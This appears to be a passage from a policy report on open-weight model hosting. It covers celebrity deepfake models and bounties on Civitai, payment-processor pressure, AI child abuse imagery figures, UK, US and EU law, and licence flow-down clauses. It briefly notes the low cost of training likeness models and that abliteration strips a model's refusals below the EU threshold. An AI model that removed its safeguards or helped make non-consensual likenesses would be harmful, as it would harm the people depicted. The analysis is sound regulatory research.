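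Civitai was therefore an inference host as well as a hub, but it could block prompts only in its own generator.

### How many models depicted real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how many such models people could download. The researchers collected every model on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", after an initial check suggested that nearly all of these were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. They found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each. Users added almost 2,400 of the models in December 2024 alone.

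The total counts models rather than people, and several uploaders may have made models of the same actor. It excludes models without the tag and those shared privately. Not all the subjects were famous. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The researchers read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, leaving out little-used ones. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face hosted 197. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the Flux add-ons that users uploaded to Civitai depicted real people.

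It is harder to establish how many of the models were for sexual images, because Hawkins and colleagues relied on names, tags and descriptions and, for ethical reasons, did not generate any pictures. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to choose milder words. One description told users that the model leaned towards explicit pictures because of its training data.

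Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs to train a model of a person's likeness, and one online tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes with 24 GB of graphics memory. These figures come from the makers' own descriptions rather than from tests. The study concludes that a consumer laptop is enough, which is somewhat optimistic because 24 GB is the memory of a top gaming card. But a person without such a card could still download a finished model or pay for a new one.

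Banning the most active uploaders would have removed only part of the supply. The celebrity models came from 2,804 accounts, half of which had uploaded only one model. The most active account had uploaded 975, less than 3% of the total.

Civitai's rules at the time prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on the site, but not models of real people, so an uploader could comply by illustrating a model's page with modest pictures. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter and forbade publishing content without the consent of the people it represents. Even so, the sample included nearly 200 models of real people hosted on Hugging Face, none of which mentioned consent.

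Civitai did better at protecting children. The researchers found no models for photorealistic pictures of minors, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery. This suggests that the company could enforce a rule about models when the rule was clear.

### Paid requests

Civitai called its paid requests bounties. A user described the model or image they wanted, attached example pictures and offered Buzz, the site's currency, which cost $1 per 1,000. Other users then competed to fulfil the request.

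Many of the first requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*. At least one was for a private person with no significant public presence online. Paid requests probably made the most difference in cases like this one, since Civitai was unlikely to already have a model of someone unknown.

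Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for LoRAs and 30% for images. Requesters awarded the payment in 84% of cases. Sexual or otherwise mature requests made up 48% of the total, and by September 2024 they were more than half of each week's new requests. The average payment was $6.00 for these requests and $5.30 for the rest, although some users arranged further payments in the comments.

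OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged likely requests for deepfakes, and a person checked each one and confirmed 323, or 6.7% of the total, 289 of them for deepfakes of women. Only 24 were classed as mature. The real numbers are probably higher, because the person checked only the requests that GPT-4.1 had flagged. GPT-4.1 also refused to process the most explicit pictures, so it classified requests containing mature images from the title and description alone.

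Civitai had no reliable way to establish consent. In four cases, requesters said the person depicted was themselves or their spouse. In one of these, the requester said so only after other users questioned the ethics of the request. Neither the other users nor the person depicted could verify these claims on the site.

Civitai banned requests involving real people in August 2024, but users kept posting them, and some were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper. The site had a notice for such requests saying that only non-sexual images were allowed. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for deepfakes but on only 14 of the 24 mature ones (58%).

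### Pressure from payment companies

Payment companies had more effect than Civitai's own ban on requests. Earlier in 2025, Civitai had banned several kinds of extreme sexual content under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped users from earning money with real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find.

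Despite these changes, Civitai lost its card processor and announced that it would pause card payments from 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. After that date, users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships.

That same week, Civitai banned all likenesses of real people. The ban, set out in *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, covers models and images of celebrities, influencers and private individuals, even when the content is not sexual. Civitai said specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also attributed the ban partly to new rules in the United States and Europe.

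Because the ban was broad, uploaders could no longer comply by choosing modest pictures, which closed the loophole that Hawkins and colleagues had described. The ban also removed harmless material, such as models for political satire or non-sexual portraits of actors.

### Where the models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their models before deleting them. Users organised on Discord, a chat service, to archive as many as possible, and 404 Media traced the 5,000 models on Hugging Face to this effort. These are about 15% of the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted months earlier. The true share may be smaller, because the number on Civitai had been growing fast. The rest may have gone to private collections or other sites, or disappeared.

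Many users and model makers moved to Tensor.Art, another site for sharing models and generating images. In July 2025 it restricted models and posts involving pornography or real celebrities, also because of payment processors. Tensor.Art called the restriction temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The article concluded that the makers of such models were running out of easy places to host them.

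The pressure on Civitai reduced convenience more than it reduced access to the model files. People with a suitable graphics card and a saved copy of a model lost almost nothing, but those who relied on Civitai could no longer use it to find or commission models of real people, or to generate images of them. A model copied to Hugging Face can still be downloaded, but the copy doesn't replace Civitai's system of paid requests for new models, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as absent from comparable platforms. Both studies of Civitai collected their data before the May 2025 ban, so they can't show whether it reduced the number of deepfakes.

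Payment companies also have more power over some hosts than others. Civitai and Tensor.Art needed card payments from individual users, and losing those payments threatened their business. Hugging Face probably depends less on such customers, and people who exchange files privately may not need a payment company at all. Pressuring several sites at once therefore does more than pressuring one, but it still tends to push the models towards places that payment companies can't influence.

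Newer tools may also make likeness models less important. CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), from a company that sells face-recognition software, warns that a single ordinary photo is now enough for a sexual deepfake. General image tools on Hugging Face undressed women in AI Forensics' tests, which also suggests that likeness models are becoming less necessary. A ban on models of particular people does not affect a tool that can work from a photo of anyone.

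Some people are also moving to their own computers to make sexual deepfakes. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* connects this to the growing legal risk of sharing such deepfakes.

### Child abuse imagery and local models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, has the clearest evidence that offenders prefer local models. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as offenders' "tool of choice", because they run offline, accept any prompt and have no effective moderation.

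IWF analysts also saw offenders on dark web forums advise each other against cloud services because a company might keep their data and identify them. Some forums banned members who tried to use such services. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring deters some people. It also means stricter monitoring by hosts would do little about these offenders, because they already avoid those hosts.

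The evidence comes from forums whose members take care to stay anonymous, so it may not describe less careful offenders. The IWF also found abuse images on chatbot services on the ordinary web, and reports that people without technical skill can now produce such images with a single application. Hosts' safeguards matter more for people who use these services than for those who can run a model at home.

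Offenders have adapted the add-on technique that Civitai's users relied on. On one dark web forum in December 2025, the IWF found 202 models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims and child actors. The files are small, so offenders can easily share them again after they are removed. Public pressure worked to some extent on Civitai, but it is not an option with an anonymous forum.

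*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes that these figures cover only still images. It adds that a British reporting service had already received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed someone had faked or altered images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

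The number of videos rose even more sharply, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) classed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos it saw. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* points to a large expansion in open video models that year.

According to the same page, the totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. A single large collection could therefore raise the count without a matching rise in production. But analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they may count some realistic fakes as photographs. The figures are good evidence of growth but not of its exact rate, and they do not show how much of the imagery came from open models.

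### Laws on models, hosts and images

A law against sexual deepfakes applies only after someone has made one. The UK has also created offences that cover the tools for making them, while the main US federal law deals with publication.

| Law | Model | Host | Image | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Yes, if someone made or adapted it for this purpose | Yes, with a defence for user uploads | No, but earlier UK laws ban the images | Passed in April 2026; not in force in late August |
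| UK rules on adult intimate images | Yes, if it is an intimate-image generator | Yes, including a 48-hour removal duty | Yes | Passed in April 2026 |
| US Take It Down Act | No | Only for images that users publish on it | Yes | In force; removal duty since May 2026 |

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so the law covers both an add-on file on a home computer and a website that generates such images for customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

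A general image model falls outside the offence even if someone could misuse it, because nobody made or adapted it to produce abuse imagery. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government says it is targeting offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers. Before the Act, UK law already criminalised making, possessing and sharing the images, but not possessing a model trained to produce them.

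A hub that stores a user's upload does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. Hubs therefore have a strong reason to act on reports, but this offence does not require them to test uploads. A host that chose and installed such a model itself could not rely on that protection, because it covers only what users provide. The host would have to prove that it neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the model was for.

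The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 New Offences* explains that many of its offences needed further regulations before they took effect. On 25 August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked this offence as not in force. In October, InternetUA quoted a government representative as saying that the UK had banned such models. The offence may have taken effect by then, or the representative may have been referring to the Act's passage.

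Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* reports that, for images of adults, the Act adds a duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours and an offence for intimate-image generators that applies to both individuals and companies. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* says the offence covers making, adapting, supplying and offering these tools, but apparently not possessing them. If possession is not covered, a person could be prosecuted for sharing a model that undresses adults but not for keeping a copy.

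President Trump signed the US Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, three days before the date on Civitai's notice. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A woman could use the Act to get a sexual deepfake removed from a public website, but not to get the model that produced it removed from a hub.

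US federal law had no specific offence for child abuse image generators when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) published its report in March 2026. People who produce AI-generated abuse imagery can be prosecuted under child abuse or obscenity laws, but one federal district court found that the constitution may protect purely private possession of it. The European Union was negotiating a directive that would criminalise making, possessing and sharing models designed for such imagery. The IWF was still calling for EU action in October, in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

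The UK offence on child abuse image generators covers the most local use because it applies to possession. Police still have to find the model, which is most likely when they seize a computer for another reason or when the owner shares the model or its images.

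## Licence restrictions that hosts must pass on

Many of the image models that people use to make sexual deepfakes have licences that forbid this use. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) report that almost all open image models like Stable Diffusion have such bans. They knew of no developer that had sued anyone for breaking one.

A developer's licence applies most directly to the company that downloads the weights. That company's customers may never see the weights or the licence. Some developers therefore add a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes on the model to bind the next user to the same restrictions.

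### What four kinds of licence require

BigScience, an open research project that built the language model BLOOM, wrote one of the first general licences of this kind, OpenRAIL-M. Under the licence (BigScience, 2022), offering a model over an API counts as distribution. The host must put the use restrictions into its customer agreement as an enforceable provision, give recipients a copy of the licence and require all its users to comply. The 13 restrictions include bans on harassing people, impersonating them without their consent and giving medical advice. None mentions malware or weapons, so only the general ban on illegal use would cover those.

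OpenRAIL-M has no general termination clause and calls its copyright permission irrevocable. The permission is still subject to the licence's conditions, so a developer could argue that a host in breach had lost it. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a guide to a related licence for coding models, says those models have no built-in way to do this. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, wondered how far the drafters meant to take action against unethical uses and how far they only wanted to express concern.

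Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the models before Gemma 4, have a similar clause requiring hosts to pass on restrictions. They are also written to bind anyone who uses Gemma through a hosted service, whether or not the host mentions them. If a host breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the host must then delete every copy of Gemma, including modified ones.

The conditions in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) apply to anyone who makes available a service containing Llama, which most naturally includes an API, although the agreement does not define distribution. The host must display "Built with Llama", supply the agreement with any Llama materials it hands over and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. The licence doesn't expressly require the host to bind its customers, but its terms are written to bind everyone who uses any part of Llama. It is unclear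 whether that includes someone who only sends prompts to a hosted copy. Meta can end the licence of a host that breaks its terms.

The conditions of the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences apply to copies of the files. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2 repeats the standard MIT condition that copies must include the copyright and permission notices. A host that sells only the model's answers does not distribute copies, so it has no conditions to pass on to its customers.

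| Licence | Does API access count as distribution? | Must the host bind its customers? | Can the developer end the host's rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M | Yes, expressly | Yes | No general termination clause; claims a right to restrict misuse remotely |
| Earlier Gemma terms | Yes, expressly | Yes | Yes, for any breach |
| Llama 4 | Not defined, but the conditions cover services | Not expressly | Yes, for any breach |
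| MIT and Apache 2.0 | No | No | Not over how customers use the model |

### One restriction from Google to a user

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans generating content for scams, phishing or malware. Suppose a host runs Gemma 3 27B for a company that makes an email-writing app, and someone uses the app to write a phishing message. On paper, the ban reaches that person in four steps:

1. The host downloads Gemma and accepts Google's terms, which include the ban.
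2. The host writes the ban into its agreement with the app company and supplies a copy of Google's terms.
3. The app company offers Gemma's abilities over the web, which Google also counts as distribution. It therefore has to put the ban into its own terms and notify its users.
4. The user accepts the app's terms, then breaks them by asking for the phishing message.

Each company can cut off its own customer, and Google can end the host's right to use Gemma. But Google does not see the prompt. Its terms don't require the host or the app company to monitor use or report violations, so Google would probably learn of the message only if someone complained.

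### Where the chain breaks

#### A host leaves the restriction out

Databricks, a data company that also hosts models, gives its customers a list of models with links to their licences and use policies. It describes the links as a convenience and, like DeepInfra, makes customers responsible for complying with the terms.

A general clause requiring customers to obey the model's licence is probably enough for Llama, since Meta does not expressly ask hosts to bind anyone. It is less clearly enough for Gemma 3 or a model under OpenRAIL-M. A court might accept the clause as an enforceable provision, but a customer who reads only that clause does not learn that phishing or medical advice is prohibited. The Gemma and OpenRAIL-M licences also require notice of the restrictions and a copy of the terms.

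For Moonshot's Kimi models, Databricks goes further than a list of links and sets separate customer terms. It can suspend access immediately if it reasonably suspects that a customer has broken them.

#### A modified model carries another licence

Someone can fine-tune a Gemma 3 model and upload the result to a hub under the MIT licence. This does not remove the original restrictions, because Google's terms, like OpenRAIL-M, also cover modified versions and models trained on the original's outputs to imitate it. A host that relies on the MIT label would wrongly conclude that it has no restrictions to pass on.

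This kind of relabelling is common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced how licences change when people derive new models from existing ones on Hugging Face. The licences can be ranked so that 84% of the changes run from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. Gemma's ranks first, and seven of the top eight are Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licences, so the changes tended to run from restrictive licences to permissive ones. The study suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action, although some uploaders may have just picked a familiar licence from a menu.

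Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences one step further, from models into the software that uses them. They collected data on 1.6 million models up to April 2025 and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned these models and analysed the code to exclude models that appeared only in comments. That left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. They used a scanning program to identify the projects' licences and a set of rules to compare these with the models' licences.

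Of the 362,424 links between a model and a project that could be compared, 128,568 (35.5%) broke the rules. In 84.9% of these violations, the model had a licence written specifically for AI and the project had a permissive one such as MIT. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project that also had an AI-specific licence. Because one project can use several models, these percentages of links do not give the share of projects that dropped a restriction.

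The 35.5% also depends heavily on the rules used to detect conflicts. The European Commission's licence tool found conflicts in 3.2% of links, and the rules from an earlier study found them in 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues fairly reply that older tools don't detect restrictions on use. But a Python program often names a model and downloads it from Hugging Face when it runs. The MIT licence on such a program covers the developer's code and isn't necessarily meant to change the licence on the weights. Some of the violations probably come from developers who licensed their own code correctly but forgot to mention the model's terms. That omission can still leave the next user unaware of the restriction. The study did not examine hosts, which have customer contracts and often lawyers to check them.

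#### The user never agrees

US courts generally enforce a website's terms if visitors had reasonable notice of them. Meta and Stability AI require people to click to accept a licence before downloading models from their official pages. However, Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing. They also found that Stability AI's own demonstration of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on Hugging Face linked to no terms. Strangers who use open Ollama servers don't agree to any terms either.

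### Could a developer enforce the restrictions in court?

Ordinary open-source licences rely on copyright, which forbids copying without permission. The licence grants permission on certain conditions, and someone who ignores them may be infringing copyright even if they never signed anything. Henderson and Lemley doubt that licences for open-weight models can be enforced this way, because US copyright law probably does not protect the weights.

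Copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the training data and methods, an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. The weights also work as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and copyright doesn't protect procedures. Compiled software is the best counterexample, since courts protect it even though it too consists of numbers people can't easily read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a person wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

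A developer could try to rely on copyright in something other than the weights themselves. It probably has copyright in the program it supplies for running the model, but a host can use vLLM or another program instead. It could also argue that the weights contain copyrighted text, but that argument would help the writers and publishers who are suing AI companies over their training data.

#### Contracts and who accepts them

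Without copyright, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Google could bring a claim against a host that accepted the Gemma terms, but its claim would be much weaker against a host that got a relabelled copy from someone else.

Federal copyright law can also override a contract claim that is equivalent to a copyright claim. US appeals courts disagree about when this happens. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that limited commercial use of the packaged database it came with. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics site, that Google had broken the site's terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not hold the copyright in the lyrics, much as an AI developer might not hold copyright in its weights.

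Henderson and Lemley expect terms that forbid competing models to fare worst in such disputes. Narrow bans on harmful use have a better chance, because a ban on impersonation, for example, concerns privacy and deception more than copying. A host might therefore have to take Google's ban on phishing more seriously than a clause against training a rival model.

#### What the developer could win

Even a successful claim might achieve little. The developer would need to show what it had lost when someone used its model to write a phishing email, and the victim bears most of that loss. A court could order a host to stop serving the model, but the order would not apply to copies held by people outside the case.

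Other laws do not fill the gap. The main US anti-hacking law punishes people who enter parts of a computer system that are closed to them. Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to apply it to someone who removes a model's refusals, because the developer has already released all the weights.

Developers have their own reasons to avoid a test case. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms may have prohibited this use. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce its terms strictly, those websites could use the same argument against the developer. If the developer lost, hosts would know that they could ignore similar terms.

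As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use restriction against a host or anyone else. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. Those notices concerned copying the model, not how people used it. Hugging Face came closer to enforcing a use restriction when it removed a Xi Jinping voice model, partly over the voice software's terms. But it was acting as a hub, and no court had to decide whether those terms were enforceable.

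Public authorities can use ordinary law instead of a model licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make intimate images without consent. The case relied on California's business laws, so the city did not have to prove that anyone had accepted a model licence.

### The case for use restrictions

Use restrictions can work even if the developer never sues. A host whose terms ban phishing can suspend a user who breaks the ban without proving that it owns the weights or has lost money. Henderson and Lemley make a similar point about developers of closed models, who can simply revoke access. An inference host has the same power over customers who use its copy of an open-weight model, and a flow-down clause gives the host a reason to include the restriction in its terms.

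Large hosts are also easier to influence than anonymous users because they are identifiable companies, often download from the developer's official page, and may want early access to its next model. Henderson and Lemley accept that business users may follow legally doubtful terms to avoid an expensive dispute. They also cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even when they are unenforceable. A licence can also restrict some speech, such as hate speech, that the US constitution prevents the government from banning.

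Standard wording would make licence restrictions easier for hosts to follow. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff et al., 2024) compares 77 clauses from seven licences and sorts them into 22 types. Almost all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The paper proposes standard clauses that developers can combine as needed. A host with dozens of models could then write one set of customer terms to cover most of them, instead of checking each licence for small differences.

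These arguments are convincing for companies that want to comply, but much less so for a host that deliberately sells uncensored access, because it does not want to enforce the rule and the developer may be unable to make it do so.

Broad restrictions can also stop useful work. OpenRAIL-M's ban on medical advice has no exception for a doctor who checks every answer. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 prohibits removing safety measures, and Henderson and Lemley point out that it has no exception for researchers who remove them to test the model. These researchers may obey the ban even though criminals ignore it. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly, so that enforcement does not depend on whether a company wants to act.

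### What the models of 2026 leave to pass on

Several leading developers now release models without any use restrictions for hosts to pass on. Google dropped its own terms with Gemma 4, the first Gemma released under the Apache 2.0 licence. Google said in its announcement on 2 April 2026 that developers wanted autonomy, control and clarity, and could now avoid "prescriptive terms of service". A host that serves Gemma 3 must forbid phishing in its customer terms, a requirement that does not apply to the more capable Gemma 4.

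Huxiu (2026), in *开源模型商业化转向*, compares recent licences from Chinese developers. With Gemma 4 added, they fall into two groups.

| Model | Licence | What a host has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | No use restriction to pass on |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | MIT | No use restriction to pass on |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | No use restriction to pass on |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | No use restriction to pass on |
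| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own terms | Sign a separate agreement above a revenue threshold |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own terms | Sign a separate agreement above a revenue threshold |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own terms | Meet commercial conditions above a revenue threshold |

At least four of the seven therefore have no use restriction for hosts to pass on. The new conditions that Huxiu describes for the other three are commercial and do not concern safety. The table covers only selected prominent models. A broader count in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found responsible-AI licences on 12.1% of models and open-source licences on 61.5%. Older restrictions still apply to people using Llama or Gemma 3.

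Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is aimed at hosts. Its main clause, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have had combined revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. The threshold counts all revenue, not just income from K3. In Huxiu's example, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from model access is exempt, but a cloud giant that has only just begun to offer K3 is not.

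The technology newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" and suggests that almost every cloud platform reselling models exceeds it. One exception is SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of tokens and whose 2025 revenue it puts at about $7.7 million. Huxiu also reports that Moonshot has discussed revenue shares of up to 30% with companies including DigitalOcean and Microsoft.

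Agreements like these could impose safety rules more reliably than a flow-down clause. Two companies that negotiate and sign a contract both know what they have agreed to, and US courts are less likely to override a promise to pay than a one-sided restriction on copying. Moonshot could, for example, require a host to run a filter or suspend customers who write malware, though neither Huxiu nor Willison reports that Moonshot has done so. A host that found such conditions too burdensome could instead offer DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is available under the MIT licence.

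## What the law asks of hosts, hubs and local runners

A host can avoid a developer's licence by serving a different model, but it still has to follow the law where its customers live. Two detailed European Union laws are relevant. The AI Act regulates AI models and systems much as other EU laws regulate products. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates companies that store or pass on other people's information. Both also apply to companies based outside the EU that serve people in it.

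### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and most of the roles exist only for AI systems. A model is the trained component, while a system is something people can use, such as a chatbot, which adds parts like an interface. Three definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* matter most for hosting:

- A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even for free.
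- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity.
- A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain, apart from an importer, who makes an AI system available in the EU.

The Act therefore has no category for deployers or distributors of models, so a company that only passes on someone else's weights may have no role under it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added the idea of a downstream modifier, a company that changes another company's general-purpose model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models and bases its decisions on the guidelines, so companies have good reason to follow them.

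| Company | Role for the model | Role for a system | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub that stores an unchanged model | None; the developer who uploads it is the provider | Possible, if visitors can run the model on the site | Storage: stated in the guidelines. Running: unclear |
| Host that sells API access to an unchanged model | Usually none | Provider, if it offers a chatbot or similar product under its own name | Follows from the definitions, but the guidelines have no such example |
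| Host that retrains the model first | Provider, if the change is large enough | Same as for an unchanged model | The guidelines give a threshold, but only as an indication |
| Maker of a local runner | Usually none | Unclear, with an exemption for most open-source systems | Interpretation |

### What the developer has to do

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

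Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

#### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models don't have to produce either kind of documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, and the exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

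A model with published weights qualifies only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The European Commission lists terms that would disqualify a licence, including research-only use, extra conditions above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for some uses. Kimi K3's licence very probably fails this test because it requires a separate agreement from model sellers with revenue above $20 million. The MIT licence for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Apache 2.0 licence for Gemma 4 should pass.

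The Commission allows narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on making weapons would fit that description better than OpenRAIL-M's ban on all medical advice.

A developer can sell hosted access and keep the exemption, as long as the paid service is optional and the weights remain free. It loses the exemption if its own paid platform is the only place to use the model. The exemption depends on the developer's terms, so another company's charges for inference shouldn't affect it.

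The licence may not matter for the largest models. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so K3, with about 104 billion active parameters, would pass 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size. Moonshot would then have the full set of duties under any licence.

#### When the duties apply

EU legislators changed several dates in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

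| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers; duties to disclose AI interactions and mark generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
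| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or built into regulated products |

Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model. The developer of an open-weight model could delete only its own upload. Hosts that serve other copies are usually not providers, so it is unclear whether such an order would bind them.

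### Selling access to an unchanged model

A developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there, whether through an API, a hub or a cloud service. If Google uploads Gemma to Hugging Face for anyone in Europe to download, a host that starts selling access the next day has none of the model provider's duties, because it neither developed the model nor offered it first.

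An exception applies when a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where its model may be used. If another company builds that model into a system and offers the system there, the European Commission considers that company the model's provider. The company would then have to document a model that someone else trained, possibly without access to the training data. A European host should therefore check a licence for geographical limits as well as forbidden uses.

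A host's API may also be a system in its own right. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) says in its introduction that a model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. A chat website clearly has a user interface, but a bare API is harder to classify, especially if the host adds a filter and its own system message. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) criticises the Commission for not clearly defining "AI model", which makes it hard to tell where the model ends and the system begins.

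A host that provides a system must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. These duties don't require the host to refuse harmful requests.

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) found it "not trivial" to decide who would be responsible under the Act for Hugging Face's inference widgets and Spaces. The company turned the widgets on by default for public models, though uploaders could change the settings.

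### Retraining a model before serving it

The Commission expects a modifier to become the provider of the changed model when

computation used for the modification > computation used to train the original ÷ 3

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

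Few companies that retrain a model come close to the threshold of a third of the original computation. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a host would reach the threshold at roughly 5 trillion, since retraining leaves the number of parameters unchanged. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts to reduce R1's political censorship. Even if each prompt and its answer came to 5,000 tokens, the total would be 200 million tokens, or 1/25,000 of the threshold.

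For an ordinary model, a host that did pass it would have to document only its own changes and the data it had added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the host would take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The one-third threshold is a poor way to catch uncensored models because it is based on computation, which is a reasonable measure of how much a model has learned but not of how much protection someone has removed. Abliteration needs almost no training, so a host could strip a model of its refusals and sell access to the result while staying far below the threshold.

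Such a host could still arguably be treated as a provider. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. Removing the refusals of a model that can help with cyberattacks could well change its systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. A host would cite that sentence in its defence, and would probably have the better argument until the Commission or a court decides a case.

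### Local runners and their users

Ollama does not develop most of the models in its library and is rarely the first to offer them in Europe, so, like Hugging Face, it is usually not a model provider. Its program is harder to classify because it becomes a working chatbot only when the user downloads a model. The AI Act exempts most systems with a free and open-source licence, which covers much of what a program like Ollama does, but the exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk, banned or subject to duties to disclose AI use.

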